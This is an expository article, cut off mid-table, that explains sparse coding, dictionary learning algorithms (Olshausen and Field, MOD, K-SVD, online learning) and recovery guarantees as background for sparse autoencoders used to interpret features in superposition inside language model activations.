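# From Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning to Sparse Autoencoders on Neural Network Activations

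## Background: features, superposition and the decomposition problem

Sparse coding describes each vector in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large collection, called a dictionary. Dictionary learning finds that collection from the data. Both grew out of visual neuroscience and signal processing in the 1990s. Interpretability researchers later applied them to the internal activity of language models, to work out what a trained network represents at a given point in its computation. From 2022 onwards they mostly used a simplified form, the sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network that learns a dictionary and computes each vector's weights in a single pass.

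### Activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, the network passes a vector (a list of numbers) from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the two additions that a standard layer makes. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far.

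The MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights, usually producing a much longer list of numbers. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. The original transformer uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5 stays at zero until its weighted input exceeds 0.5. Many newer models use smoother or gated functions instead.

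An activation x is the vector of n numbers that one such location produces for one token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses activations from the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, where n is 512. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses activations from the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with.

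Whether it makes sense to interpret a single coordinate depends on which of the two locations it comes from. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a representation such as a word embedding, and undo it in the weights that follow, without changing what the model computes. The same holds for the residual stream, so its individual coordinates have no special status. It doesn't hold for MLP neurons, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Their coordinates form what the paper calls a privileged basis, so it at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents.

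### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean or a clause describing music. A precise definition has proved difficult, and Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second, a property that people can understand, would exclude properties that a network may use but nobody has yet recognised. They worked with the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal requirement that raising or lowering the feature should change the model's behaviour in a matching way.

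Interpretation would be easy if each neuron corresponded to one feature. Some appear to, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so knowing that one is active reveals little about the input. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues describe another in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

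If neurons are the wrong unit, directions in activation space are the obvious alternative. Early evidence came from word embeddings, vectors that stand for words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises this: each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warns against building on this assumption, but the methods described here all start from it. In symbols,

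x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ = Df.

Here D is the dictionary, an n × m matrix. Each column dᵢ is an atom, a candidate feature direction. The list of coefficients f is the code of x. Atoms have length one, because otherwise doubling an atom and halving its coefficient would give the same x, and the sizes of the coefficients would be arbitrary. Most methods also subtract a fixed offset from x before decomposing it.

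### Superposition

The formula allows the number of features, m, to exceed the number of dimensions, n. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which would make the dictionary overcomplete. An n-dimensional space can contain only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using almost perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too.

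Sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time, makes this interference tolerable. In the simplest case, two features share a single dimension, one pointing up (+1) and the other down (−1). If only the first is active, with strength 1, then x = 1. Measuring x along each direction gives 1 and −1, and a ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both readings are correct. When both features are active, the readings are wrong. If their strengths are equal, they cancel and both readings are 0. If their strengths are unequal, the weaker feature's reading is 0 and the stronger one's is too small. If each feature is present on 5% of tokens, independently of the other, both are present on 0.25% of tokens, or about one in 39 of the tokens where either is present. If each is present on half of all tokens, both are present on a quarter of them, which is too often for sharing the dimension to work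 well.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone specifying them. They generated artificial codes f in which every feature was zero with a fixed probability, compressed them into fewer dimensions as x = Df, and trained the network to recover them as ReLU(DᵀDf + b), where b is a list of biases. (The paper uses n for features and m for dimensions, the reverse of the notation here.) The columns of D could have any length, and a length near zero meant that the network had dropped that feature. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were. When all features were always active, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing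 in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

The pentagon shows how the ReLU and the bias work together. Each direction in a regular pentagon has a cosine of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the two positive ones. The network makes up for the bias by lengthening the vectors slightly.

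Without the ReLU, none of this happens. For a purely linear network, the training loss is approximately

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖dᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative. Under this loss it is never worthwhile to represent more than n features. With the ReLU, when a single feature is active at full strength, the second sum becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(dᵢ·dⱼ + bⱼ)², which is zero for any overlap that is negative or small enough for the bias to cancel.

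These results come from very small networks and artificial data, and the paper is cautious about how much carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that nobody has established. The hypothesis predicts polysemantic neurons, but they can arise in other ways. Work from late 2026 disputes the hypothesis directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the polysemantic neurons of Inception v1 to architectural problems and weak tools. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition only in the residual stream.

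### Why principal components are not enough

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find important directions in data. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so PCA can find no more than n, however much data there is. If a layer with 512 neurons represents 5,000 features, PCA cannot give each feature its own direction.

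A dictionary with three atoms in two dimensions is enough to see what goes wrong:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose that each atom appears alone in a third of the data, with a coefficient of +1 or −1 equally often. PCA then returns the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The first is d₃, but the second is not a feature, and d₁ and d₂ are missing. These two directions still reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, so perfect reconstruction is not evidence that a method has found the features.

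Searching for one feature at a time does not help either. Without superposition, one could identify a feature direction, remove it from the data and look for the next in the remainder. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition rules this out, even when the direction removed really is a feature. In the example, removing d₁ projects the plane onto its vertical axis, where d₂ and d₃ point the same way.

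### Choosing between codes

Even with the correct dictionary, an activation has many possible codes. For example, x = (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ and 2d₃. Infinitely many other codes also fit, because the two coordinates give only two equations for three unknown coefficients. Choosing among them requires a further criterion, and sparse coding uses the code with the fewest atoms.

Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of non-zero coefficients in a code, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. L0 measures sparsity directly but is awkward to minimise because it changes in jumps, so L1, which changes smoothly enough to minimise in practice, serves as a substitute. The table compares three exact codes for the same x on both measures. It also gives the sum of squares, which the standard linear algebra solution minimises when a system has more than one solution.

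| Code (f₁, f₂, f₃) | L0 | L1 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The code 2d₃ has a lower L0 and a lower L1 than any other exact code. The sum of squares is lowest in the middle row, where all three atoms are active and the code is therefore not sparse.

Choosing 2d₃ assumes that the sparsest code matches the features the network used. If features 1 and 2 were active together, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, the sparsest code would be wrong, and we could not detect the error from x. The argument for accepting this risk is that most features seem to be rarely active. For example, most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King (an example from Elhage and colleagues), and language models have information about many people who are mentioned far less often. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues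 trained on Claude 3 Sonnet are consistent with this, since fewer than 300 atoms out of as many as 34 million were active on an average token. However, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training procedure penalised codes with a large L1 norm.

For a real network, the dictionary is unknown too. Given a matrix X whose columns are the activations from N tokens, the full decomposition problem is to find a dictionary D and a matrix of codes F such that X ≈ DF and most entries of F are zero.

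### Three strategies against superposition

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the overcomplete dictionary of an ordinary model after training, or combine the two by changing the model so that its dictionary is easier to find.

In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition, though the networks then performed worse. Bricken and colleagues report that they spent considerable time trying to build models without superposition, which looked like the cleanest option, before giving up. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

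They explain the result with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The example also shows polysemanticity without superposition, so polysemanticity is not proof of superposition.

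Finding the dictionary after training leaves the model unchanged, so its performance does not suffer. But nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and training has already fixed the amount of interference. Scale is another difficulty. For a very large model, Elhage and colleagues pictured a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a dictionary with perhaps a thousand times as many atoms as neurons, or more. But they recognised the mathematical problem as a fairly standard case of sparse coding, which researchers in other fields had studied since the 1990s.

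## Sparse coding and how a dictionary is learned

Sparse coding started as a hypothesis about vision. Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each responds to a particular pattern of light and dark, called its receptive field. The pattern is localised (it covers a small part of the visual field), oriented (it resembles an edge or bar at a certain angle) and bandpass (the cell responds to detail within a limited range of scales). Neuroscientists had known about these properties since the 1960s but lacked a good explanation for them.

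Horace Barlow and others looked for the reason in the images themselves. Natural scenes are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so a visual system could save effort by exploiting their regularities. Barlow proposed a code whose coefficients are as independent of one another as possible. His argument uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. The sum of the coefficients' entropies is at least the entropy of the whole code, and the two are equal only if the coefficients are independent. So if a code preserves all the information in the image, lowering the entropy of each coefficient brings the code closer to independence.

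A coefficient that is almost always near zero and occasionally large has low entropy compared with a Gaussian coefficient, which has the highest entropy possible for its variance. David Field proposed that natural images suit a code with low-entropy coefficients, because a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image.

### The experiment on natural images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether sparseness alone would produce filters like those of simple cells. Engineers already used sparse representations, but with fixed dictionaries such as wavelets, which are shifted and rescaled copies of one pattern. According to Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Olshausen and Field's new step was to learn the dictionary from the data.

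The data came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. Most of the variance in such photographs comes from gradual changes in brightness, so a squared-error measure would largely ignore fine structure. Olshausen and Field therefore filtered the images to even out the variance across scales, and removed the very finest detail. They then cut out patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so that each x was a list of 256 numbers, and started with 192 random atoms. Up to scaling constants, they minimised

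½‖x − Df‖² + λ Σᵢ S(fᵢ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. They tried three functions for S: log(1 + f²), −exp(−f²) and |f|, which makes the second term the L1 norm. All three gave similar results, and the published run used the logarithm. Each function penalizes a concentrated code less than a spread-out one of the same length. With the logarithm, for example, the penalty is 0.69 for the code (1, 0) and 0.81 for the code (0.71, 0.71).

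Learning alternated between two steps. In the first, they held the dictionary fixed and adjusted the code of one patch until the total cost had almost stopped falling. Under gradient descent, each coefficient changes at the rate

dᵢ·x − Σⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)fⱼ − λS′(fᵢ).

The first term measures how well the patch matches atom i. The second subtracts the part of that match the current code already accounts for, and the third pushes the coefficient towards zero. With the logarithmic cost, S′ is about 0.2 at both f = 0.1 and f = 10. That push is large relative to the small coefficient but negligible relative to the large one, so it shrinks weak coefficients towards zero and barely changes strong ones.

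In the second step, they held the codes fixed and moved the dictionary a little way in the direction

(x − Df)fᵀ,

averaged over 100 patches. Each atom moves towards the part of the patch that the code failed to reconstruct, in proportion to how active the atom was. Suppose that the dictionary has a single atom (1, 0), the patch is (1.2, 1.6), S is the absolute value and λ is 0.2. The best coefficient is 1.0, which leaves a residual of (0.2, 1.6). A step of size 0.1 moves the atom to (1.02, 0.16), or (0.99, 0.15) after rescaling to length one, so it has begun to turn towards the data. Olshausen and Field made about 4,000 such updates, using some 400,000 patches.

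Almost all the learned atoms were small, oriented patterns, each at a particular position and scale, but a few low-frequency atoms covered more of the patch. The atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with roughly 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for simple cells. Training reduced the average entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 to 4.0 bits and raised the kurtosis, which is high for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails, from 7 to 20. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images.

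The learned filters resemble those of simple cells closely but not exactly. This resemblance shows only that the objectives of accuracy and sparseness are sufficient to produce such filters. Olshausen and Field expected that other objectives, such as full statistical independence, might produce them too. They also did not explain some properties of simple cells, including the cells' preference for a direction of motion.

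A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to interpretability because it tested whether the algorithm could recover known components. Olshausen and Field made artificial images by adding together a few of these components. In one set the components were single pixels, in another gratings that filled the patch, and in a third overlapping, non-orthogonal striped patterns. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the components in all three sets. Nobody has a list of the true components to check against for photographs or language model activations.

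### The argument for overcomplete dictionaries

The 1996 dictionary had fewer atoms than the patches had pixels, although the filtering had also reduced the patches' effective dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studies overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than the input has effective dimensions. A larger dictionary can include more specialised atoms, so each image needs fewer of them. It can also make the code change smoothly when an image shifts slightly, whereas with a complete set of wavelets the code may change a lot. An overcomplete dictionary gives every image many possible codes, and the sparsity penalty selects one.

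This selection makes the code a nonlinear function of the input, even though the reconstruction Df is linear in the code. With the same three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (1.2, 0) has the sparse code 1.2d₁, and the input (0, 1.6) has the sparse code 1.6d₂. If the code were linear in the input, their sum, (1.2, 1.6), would have the code 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂. Its sparse code is instead 2d₃, because d₃ alone accounts for the whole input and displaces the other two atoms. Olshausen and Field suggested that this kind of competition between atoms could explain the mild nonlinearities that physiologists observe in simple cells.

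In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) found that new kinds of atom appeared alongside the familiar striped patches when the number of atoms, m, approached ten times the number of dimensions. The choice of m therefore affects which kinds of atom are learned. The larger dictionaries also produced codes with a lower L1 norm at the same accuracy, but the benefit for removing noise from images was modest.

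### The sparsity cost as a probability model

The objective also follows from a simple account of how the data arise. Suppose that each vector is x = Df plus noise, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate. Suppose also that the coefficients are independent and that each follows a Laplace distribution, with density

p(fᵢ) = (1/2b) exp(−|fᵢ|/b).

This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and b is the average size of a coefficient. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the data is proportional to the likelihood of the data times the prior probability of the code:

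p(f | x, D) ∝ exp(−‖x − Df‖²/2σ²) × Πᵢ exp(−|fᵢ|/b).

Independence is what allows the prior to be a product. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and multiplying by σ² gives, apart from a constant,

½‖x − Df‖² + (σ²/b) Σᵢ|fᵢ|.

The most probable code is therefore the one that minimises the L1 objective with λ = σ²/b, where σ² is the noise variance and b is the average magnitude of the coefficients. The penalty should be larger when the data are noisy and smaller when the coefficients are typically large. If σ² is 0.01 and b is 0.5, λ is 0.02.

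Other penalties correspond to other priors. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, note that log(1 + f²) corresponds to a Cauchy prior. They credit the Bayesian interpretation to George Harpur, who had independently developed almost the same algorithm with Prager.

The Laplace prior describes sparse features only loosely. A random draw from it is never exactly zero, whereas the hypothesis about language models is that most features are completely absent from most tokens. L1 codes contain exact zeros because the method picks the single most probable code, and the corner of |f| at zero often makes some of that code's coefficients exactly zero. The logarithmic cost has no such corner, so it produces many small coefficients but few exact zeros. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*,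 recognised that natural images may have no independent linear code, and suggested priors that allow coefficients to depend on one another. Researchers have since tested the assumption on language.

Learning the dictionary requires a further approximation. The best dictionary in the probabilistic sense is the one that makes the data most likely, and the likelihood of x is an integral over every possible code:

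p(x | D) = ∫ p(x | f, D) p(f) df.

This integral is intractable for an overcomplete dictionary, so the sparse coding algorithm uses the largest value of the integrand instead. Olshausen argues that this approximation works when the noise is small and the integrand has a single smooth peak. But the approximation also removes the only thing that stops the atoms from growing. He shows that representing each coefficient by a distribution with variance vᵢ, rather than by a single value, adds a term Σᵢ vᵢ‖dᵢ‖² to the objective, which penalizes long atoms. With single values, vᵢ is zero and the term disappears, so the algorithm has to control the lengths of the atoms separately.

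### How sparse coding differs from related methods

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) groups dictionary learning with PCA and independent component analysis (ICA) as the classical linear models of data. All three represent x as a weighted sum of directions, but they restrict the directions and weights differently.

Besides requiring perpendicular directions, PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of coordinates. In images, those correlations determine how much variation there is at each scale, but they don't capture how the variation lines up to form an edge. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. The lines disappeared when they synthesised a new image with matching statistics for pairs of pixels, but came back when they matched the statistics of 3 × 3 blocks. As a result, PCA on photographs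 gave patterns that spread across the whole patch and looked identical to those it gave on random noise with the same amount of variation at each scale.

ICA drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular and looks for coefficients that are statistically independent. Olshausen showed that the ICA algorithm of Bell and Sejnowski (1995) solves the same maximum-likelihood problem as sparse coding under a different simplification: it assumes no noise and exactly as many atoms as dimensions. The dictionary is then an invertible matrix, so each x has only one possible code, f = D⁻¹x, and there is nothing to search for. The log-likelihood becomes

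log p(x | D) = Σᵢ log p(fᵢ) − log |det D|.

The last term falls as the atoms grow longer, so ICA needs no separate limit on their length. But the simplification rules out superposition. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) point out that neither PCA nor standard ICA allows an overcomplete code or models noise separately from the signal.

K-means clustering, on the other hand, can have more directions than dimensions. It assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, so its code has a single non-zero coefficient, which must equal 1. This is too restrictive for features that combine. If ten features can each be present or absent independently, k-means needs 1,024 centres to represent every combination, whereas a sparse code needs ten atoms.

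### Why learning alternates between two steps

For N data vectors, the L1 version of the problem is to minimise

Σₜ (½‖xₜ − Dfₜ‖² + λ‖fₜ‖₁)

over the dictionary D and all the codes at once, where fₜ is the whole code of the t-th vector and ‖fₜ‖₁ is its L1 norm. Sparse inference is the half of the problem that finds the codes for a given dictionary. Authors use the term "sparse coding" sometimes for this half alone and sometimes, as Olshausen and Field do, for the whole procedure including the learning.

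Each half is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. With D fixed, the objective is a quadratic function of the codes plus a sum of absolute values. With the codes fixed, it is a quadratic function of D. The joint problem is not convex, because D and f multiply each other. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint between two points than at both of them. But with one data point x = 1, one atom d, one coefficient f and λ = 0.1, the objective is 0.1 at both d = 1, f = 1 and d = −1, f = −1, and 0.5 at their midpoint, d = 0, f = 0.

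Some of this non-convexity is harmless, because flipping the signs of atoms and their coefficients, or reordering both together, gives an equivalent solution. But the objective can also have local minima where the atoms are wrong, and an alternating method may stop at one.

If the objective uses L0 in place of L1, even sparse inference becomes hard. Mairal and colleagues explain that finding the best small subset of atoms is NP-hard for a general dictionary, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Methods based on L0 therefore use approximations such as orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which adds atoms one at a time.

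The lengths of the atoms need a limit as well, because doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would halve the L1 penalty. Repeating this would make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the codes any sparser. Olshausen and Field continually adjusted the length of each atom so that all coefficients had the same variance. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) uses the more common rule that no atom may be longer than 1. In practice the useful atoms end up at length 1, since a shorter atom would need larger coefficients. The dictionary half of the problem is convex under this rule, but it would not be if every atom had to have a length of exactly 1.

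### Three algorithms for learning the dictionary

Olshausen and Field's small gradient steps need little memory but require choosing a step size. Three later algorithms make larger or better-informed changes to the dictionary. They differ mainly in how much of the data and the codes they must keep available.

Engan and colleagues introduced the method of optimal directions in 1999. It first finds a code for every vector in the dataset with a method such as matching pursuit. It then holds all the codes fixed and solves for the entire dictionary in one calculation. With the data as the columns of X and the codes as the columns of F, the least-squares solution is

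D = XFᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹.

The method then rescales the atoms to length 1 and starts again with new codes. In its plain form, it holds all of X and F in memory and inverts an m × m matrix in every round. Accumulating the products XFᵀ and FFᵀ one vector at a time would avoid storing all of X and F, but every dictionary update would still require a full pass through the data.

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, begins each round in the same way, usually with OMP and a fixed maximum number of atoms per vector. It then updates the atoms one at a time. For atom j, it selects the vectors whose codes use that atom and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, leaving an error matrix for atom j alone to approximate. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation, finds the single direction and the coefficient for each vector that together best approximate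 this matrix. The direction, which has length 1, becomes the new atom, and the coefficients replace the old ones. Vectors that did not use the atom keep a coefficient of zero for it, so the codes stay sparse.

Updating the coefficients together with the atom can speed up learning. Suppose a dictionary with one atom is used to approximate the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and both current coefficients are 1. The method of optimal directions keeps the coefficients and moves the atom to the average, (1, 0.5), which leaves a total squared error of 2.5. K-SVD updates both, giving the atom (1, 0) and the coefficients 2 and 0, which leaves an error of 1. Its name reflects its similarity to k-means, which also alternates between assigning vectors and updating the centres. K-SVD needs the data and the codes themselves, rather than just two accumulated products, because it revises the individual coefficients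 of every vector that uses an atom.

Online dictionary learning, the method of Mairal and colleagues, updates the dictionary after each vector or small batch. They reason that a training set is only a sample, so there is little point in minimising the cost on it very precisely. Each round has three steps. The first draws a vector xₜ and finds its L1 code fₜ with the current dictionary. For this they use least-angle regression, an exact method, because simpler thresholding methods slowed down on the highly correlated atoms of learned dictionaries. The second step adds the result to two running totals:

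A ← A + fₜfₜᵀ and B ← B + xₜfₜᵀ.

The third step improves the dictionary, using only these totals. This is possible because the squared error over all the vectors so far, expanded, is

½ tr(DᵀDA) − tr(DᵀB) + a constant,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Once a vector has contributed to A and B, the algorithm can discard both the vector and its code. These are the same products that appear in the method of optimal directions, whose solution is BA⁻¹. Instead of inverting A, the online algorithm goes through the atoms in turn. For atom j it computes

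u = dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ,

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the j-th columns of A and B, and shortens u to length 1 if it is longer. The fraction is the average error on past vectors, weighted by how strongly each of them used the atom. Mairal and colleagues found that one pass through the atoms per round was enough, since the dictionary changes little between rounds.

The drawback of this saving is that the totals include old codes, computed with earlier dictionaries. Those codes are generally not the best ones for the current dictionary, so the objective that the algorithm minimises is an upper bound on the true objective for the same data. Mairal and colleagues prove that the difference disappears as the number of vectors grows. They also describe giving old codes less weight to speed up learning in practice.

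The table compares memory use for their typical image-processing problem, which has 100,000 patches of 100 pixels each, 200 atoms and about 10 active atoms per patch. It counts only the non-zero coefficients and leaves out temporary working space.

| Method | What it holds in memory | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Method of optimal directions | All data, all codes, D and an m × m matrix | About 11 million |
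| K-SVD | All data, all codes, D and the error matrix of one atom | About 11.5 million |
| Online dictionary learning | D, A, B and the current vector or batch | About 80,000 |

Only the first two figures grow with the size of the dataset. In Mairal and colleagues' experiments, the online method was also significantly faster than earlier ones on both small and large sets of image patches. They used it to learn a dictionary from a 12-megapixel photograph and fill in missing parts of the picture. The method scales poorly with the size of the dictionary, because A has m² entries for m atoms. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million atoms, so a full A would have more than 10¹⁵ entries. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which is close to Olshausen and Field's original rule, needs to store only D. Mairal and colleagues found it competitive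 with batch methods on large datasets when they tuned the step size carefully.

Mairal and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the dictionary reduces the objective to first order. The proof assumes, among other things, that the data are bounded and that each vector has a unique best code. The algorithm is not guaranteed to reach a global minimum, but neither was any other algorithm for the problem in 2009. They observe that stationary points have often been good enough for tasks such as image restoration. Those tasks only need a dictionary that reconstructs the image well, but interpreting a network depends on the individual atoms being the right ones.

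## When a sparse code or a dictionary can be recovered

The earlier examples showed that a good reconstruction can come from the wrong code or the wrong dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) treats recovering the code and recovering the dictionary as separate problems. The first is whether x determines the code f when D is known, and the second is whether a collection of activations determines D. Mathematicians have proved theorems about both for data that fit x = Df exactly or nearly.

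### Uniqueness of the code

Suppose that two different codes, f and g, give the same x. Then D(f − g) = 0, so the atoms with non-zero entries in f − g are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels out. Donoho and Elad defined the spark of a dictionary as the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. The difference f − g must therefore have at least spark(D) non-zero entries, and so must f and g between them. If f has k active atoms and

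k < spark(D)/2,

then every other code for x has more than spark(D)/2, so f is the sparsest. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, call this result elementary but surprising, because simply counting the active atoms can confirm the solution to a very hard search problem.

The three atoms used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), have a spark of 3 because any two of them are independent, but 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ − d₃ = 0. Only one-atom codes are therefore guaranteed to be unique. The vector (1, 1) has three two-atom codes, d₁ + d₂, 0.25d₁ + 1.25d₃ and −0.33d₂ + 1.67d₃. All three have an L0 of 2, so minimizing L0 does not single out one of them.

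In n dimensions the spark is at most n + 1. Atoms drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution reach this maximum with probability one, so codes with up to n/2 active atoms are unique. But *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) proved that computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard.

Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. For atoms of length one, it is the largest overlap between any two of them:

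μ = max |dᵢ·dⱼ| over all i ≠ j.

Coherence limits how few atoms can cancel out. In any weighted sum of p atoms that equals zero, the others must cancel the atom with the largest coefficient. Along that atom's direction, they can contribute at most (p − 1)μ times its coefficient, so p must be at least 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, which gives Donoho and Elad's second bound: a code is the sparsest if

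k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

In the example, the largest overlap is d₂·d₃ = 0.8. The bound is 1.125, so again it covers only one-atom codes.

Coherence is convenient, but its guarantee is weak in high dimensions. The Welch bound says that μ is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), which is close to 1/√n when there are many more atoms than dimensions. With a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, coherence can guarantee uniqueness for at most 32 active atoms, whereas the spark could guarantee it for 2,048. Coherence also depends only on the worst pair of atoms. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, the bound on the number of active atoms drops to 1.06, even for codes that use neither of them.

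Requiring coefficients to be non-negative, as sparse autoencoders usually do, sometimes makes a sparse code unique. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Their spark is 3, but non-negative codes with two active colours are still unique, because the three vectors cancel only when added in equal amounts. Non-negativity doesn't help with (1, 1) in the earlier example, where two of the three codes are non-negative.

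### When minimising L1 finds the sparsest code

Even a unique sparsest code can be hard to find. Exact L0 minimisation is NP-hard in general, and trying every set of 100 atoms from a dictionary of a million would require checking about 10⁴⁴² sets. But Bruckstein and colleagues prove that when k < ½(1 + 1/μ), minimising the L1 norm subject to Df = x gives the sparsest code. OMP finds it under the same condition. Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, extends the guarantees for both methods using cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one atom and any k others. This is less restrictive than using μ alone, which assumes that every pair of atoms overlaps as much as the worst pair.

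Tillmann and Pfetsch also give the exact condition for L1 to succeed. Every other code for x has the form f + e, where e is non-zero and De = 0. Moving from f to f + e can lower the L1 norm by at most the total size of e on the atoms that f uses, and raises it by the total size of e on all the others. L1 therefore recovers every k-atom code if, for every such e, the k entries largest in absolute value make up less than half of e's L1 norm. If this fails for some e, L1 fails to recover some k-atom code.

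In the example, every such e is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8, −1), whose L1 norm is 2.4. Its largest entry makes up 42% of that norm and its two largest make up 75%, so L1 minimization recovers all one-atom codes but only some two-atom codes. For (1, 1), the L1 norm is 2 for d₁ + d₂ and 1.5 for 0.25d₁ + 1.25d₃, so L1 minimization selects the second, even if the network activated features 1 and 2.

A third measure looks at groups of atoms instead of pairs. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define the restricted isometry constant δₛ as the smallest number for which

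(1 − δₛ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖f‖²

holds for every code f with at most s active atoms. When δₛ is small, D almost preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Two codes with k active atoms each differ in at most 2k entries, so if δ₂ₖ is below 1, D cannot map them to the same x. L1 minimisation needs a stricter condition, and δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 is a well-known one that is sufficient.

| Property | Guarantee for codes with k active atoms | Computing it | Value for the three atoms |
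|---|---|---|---|
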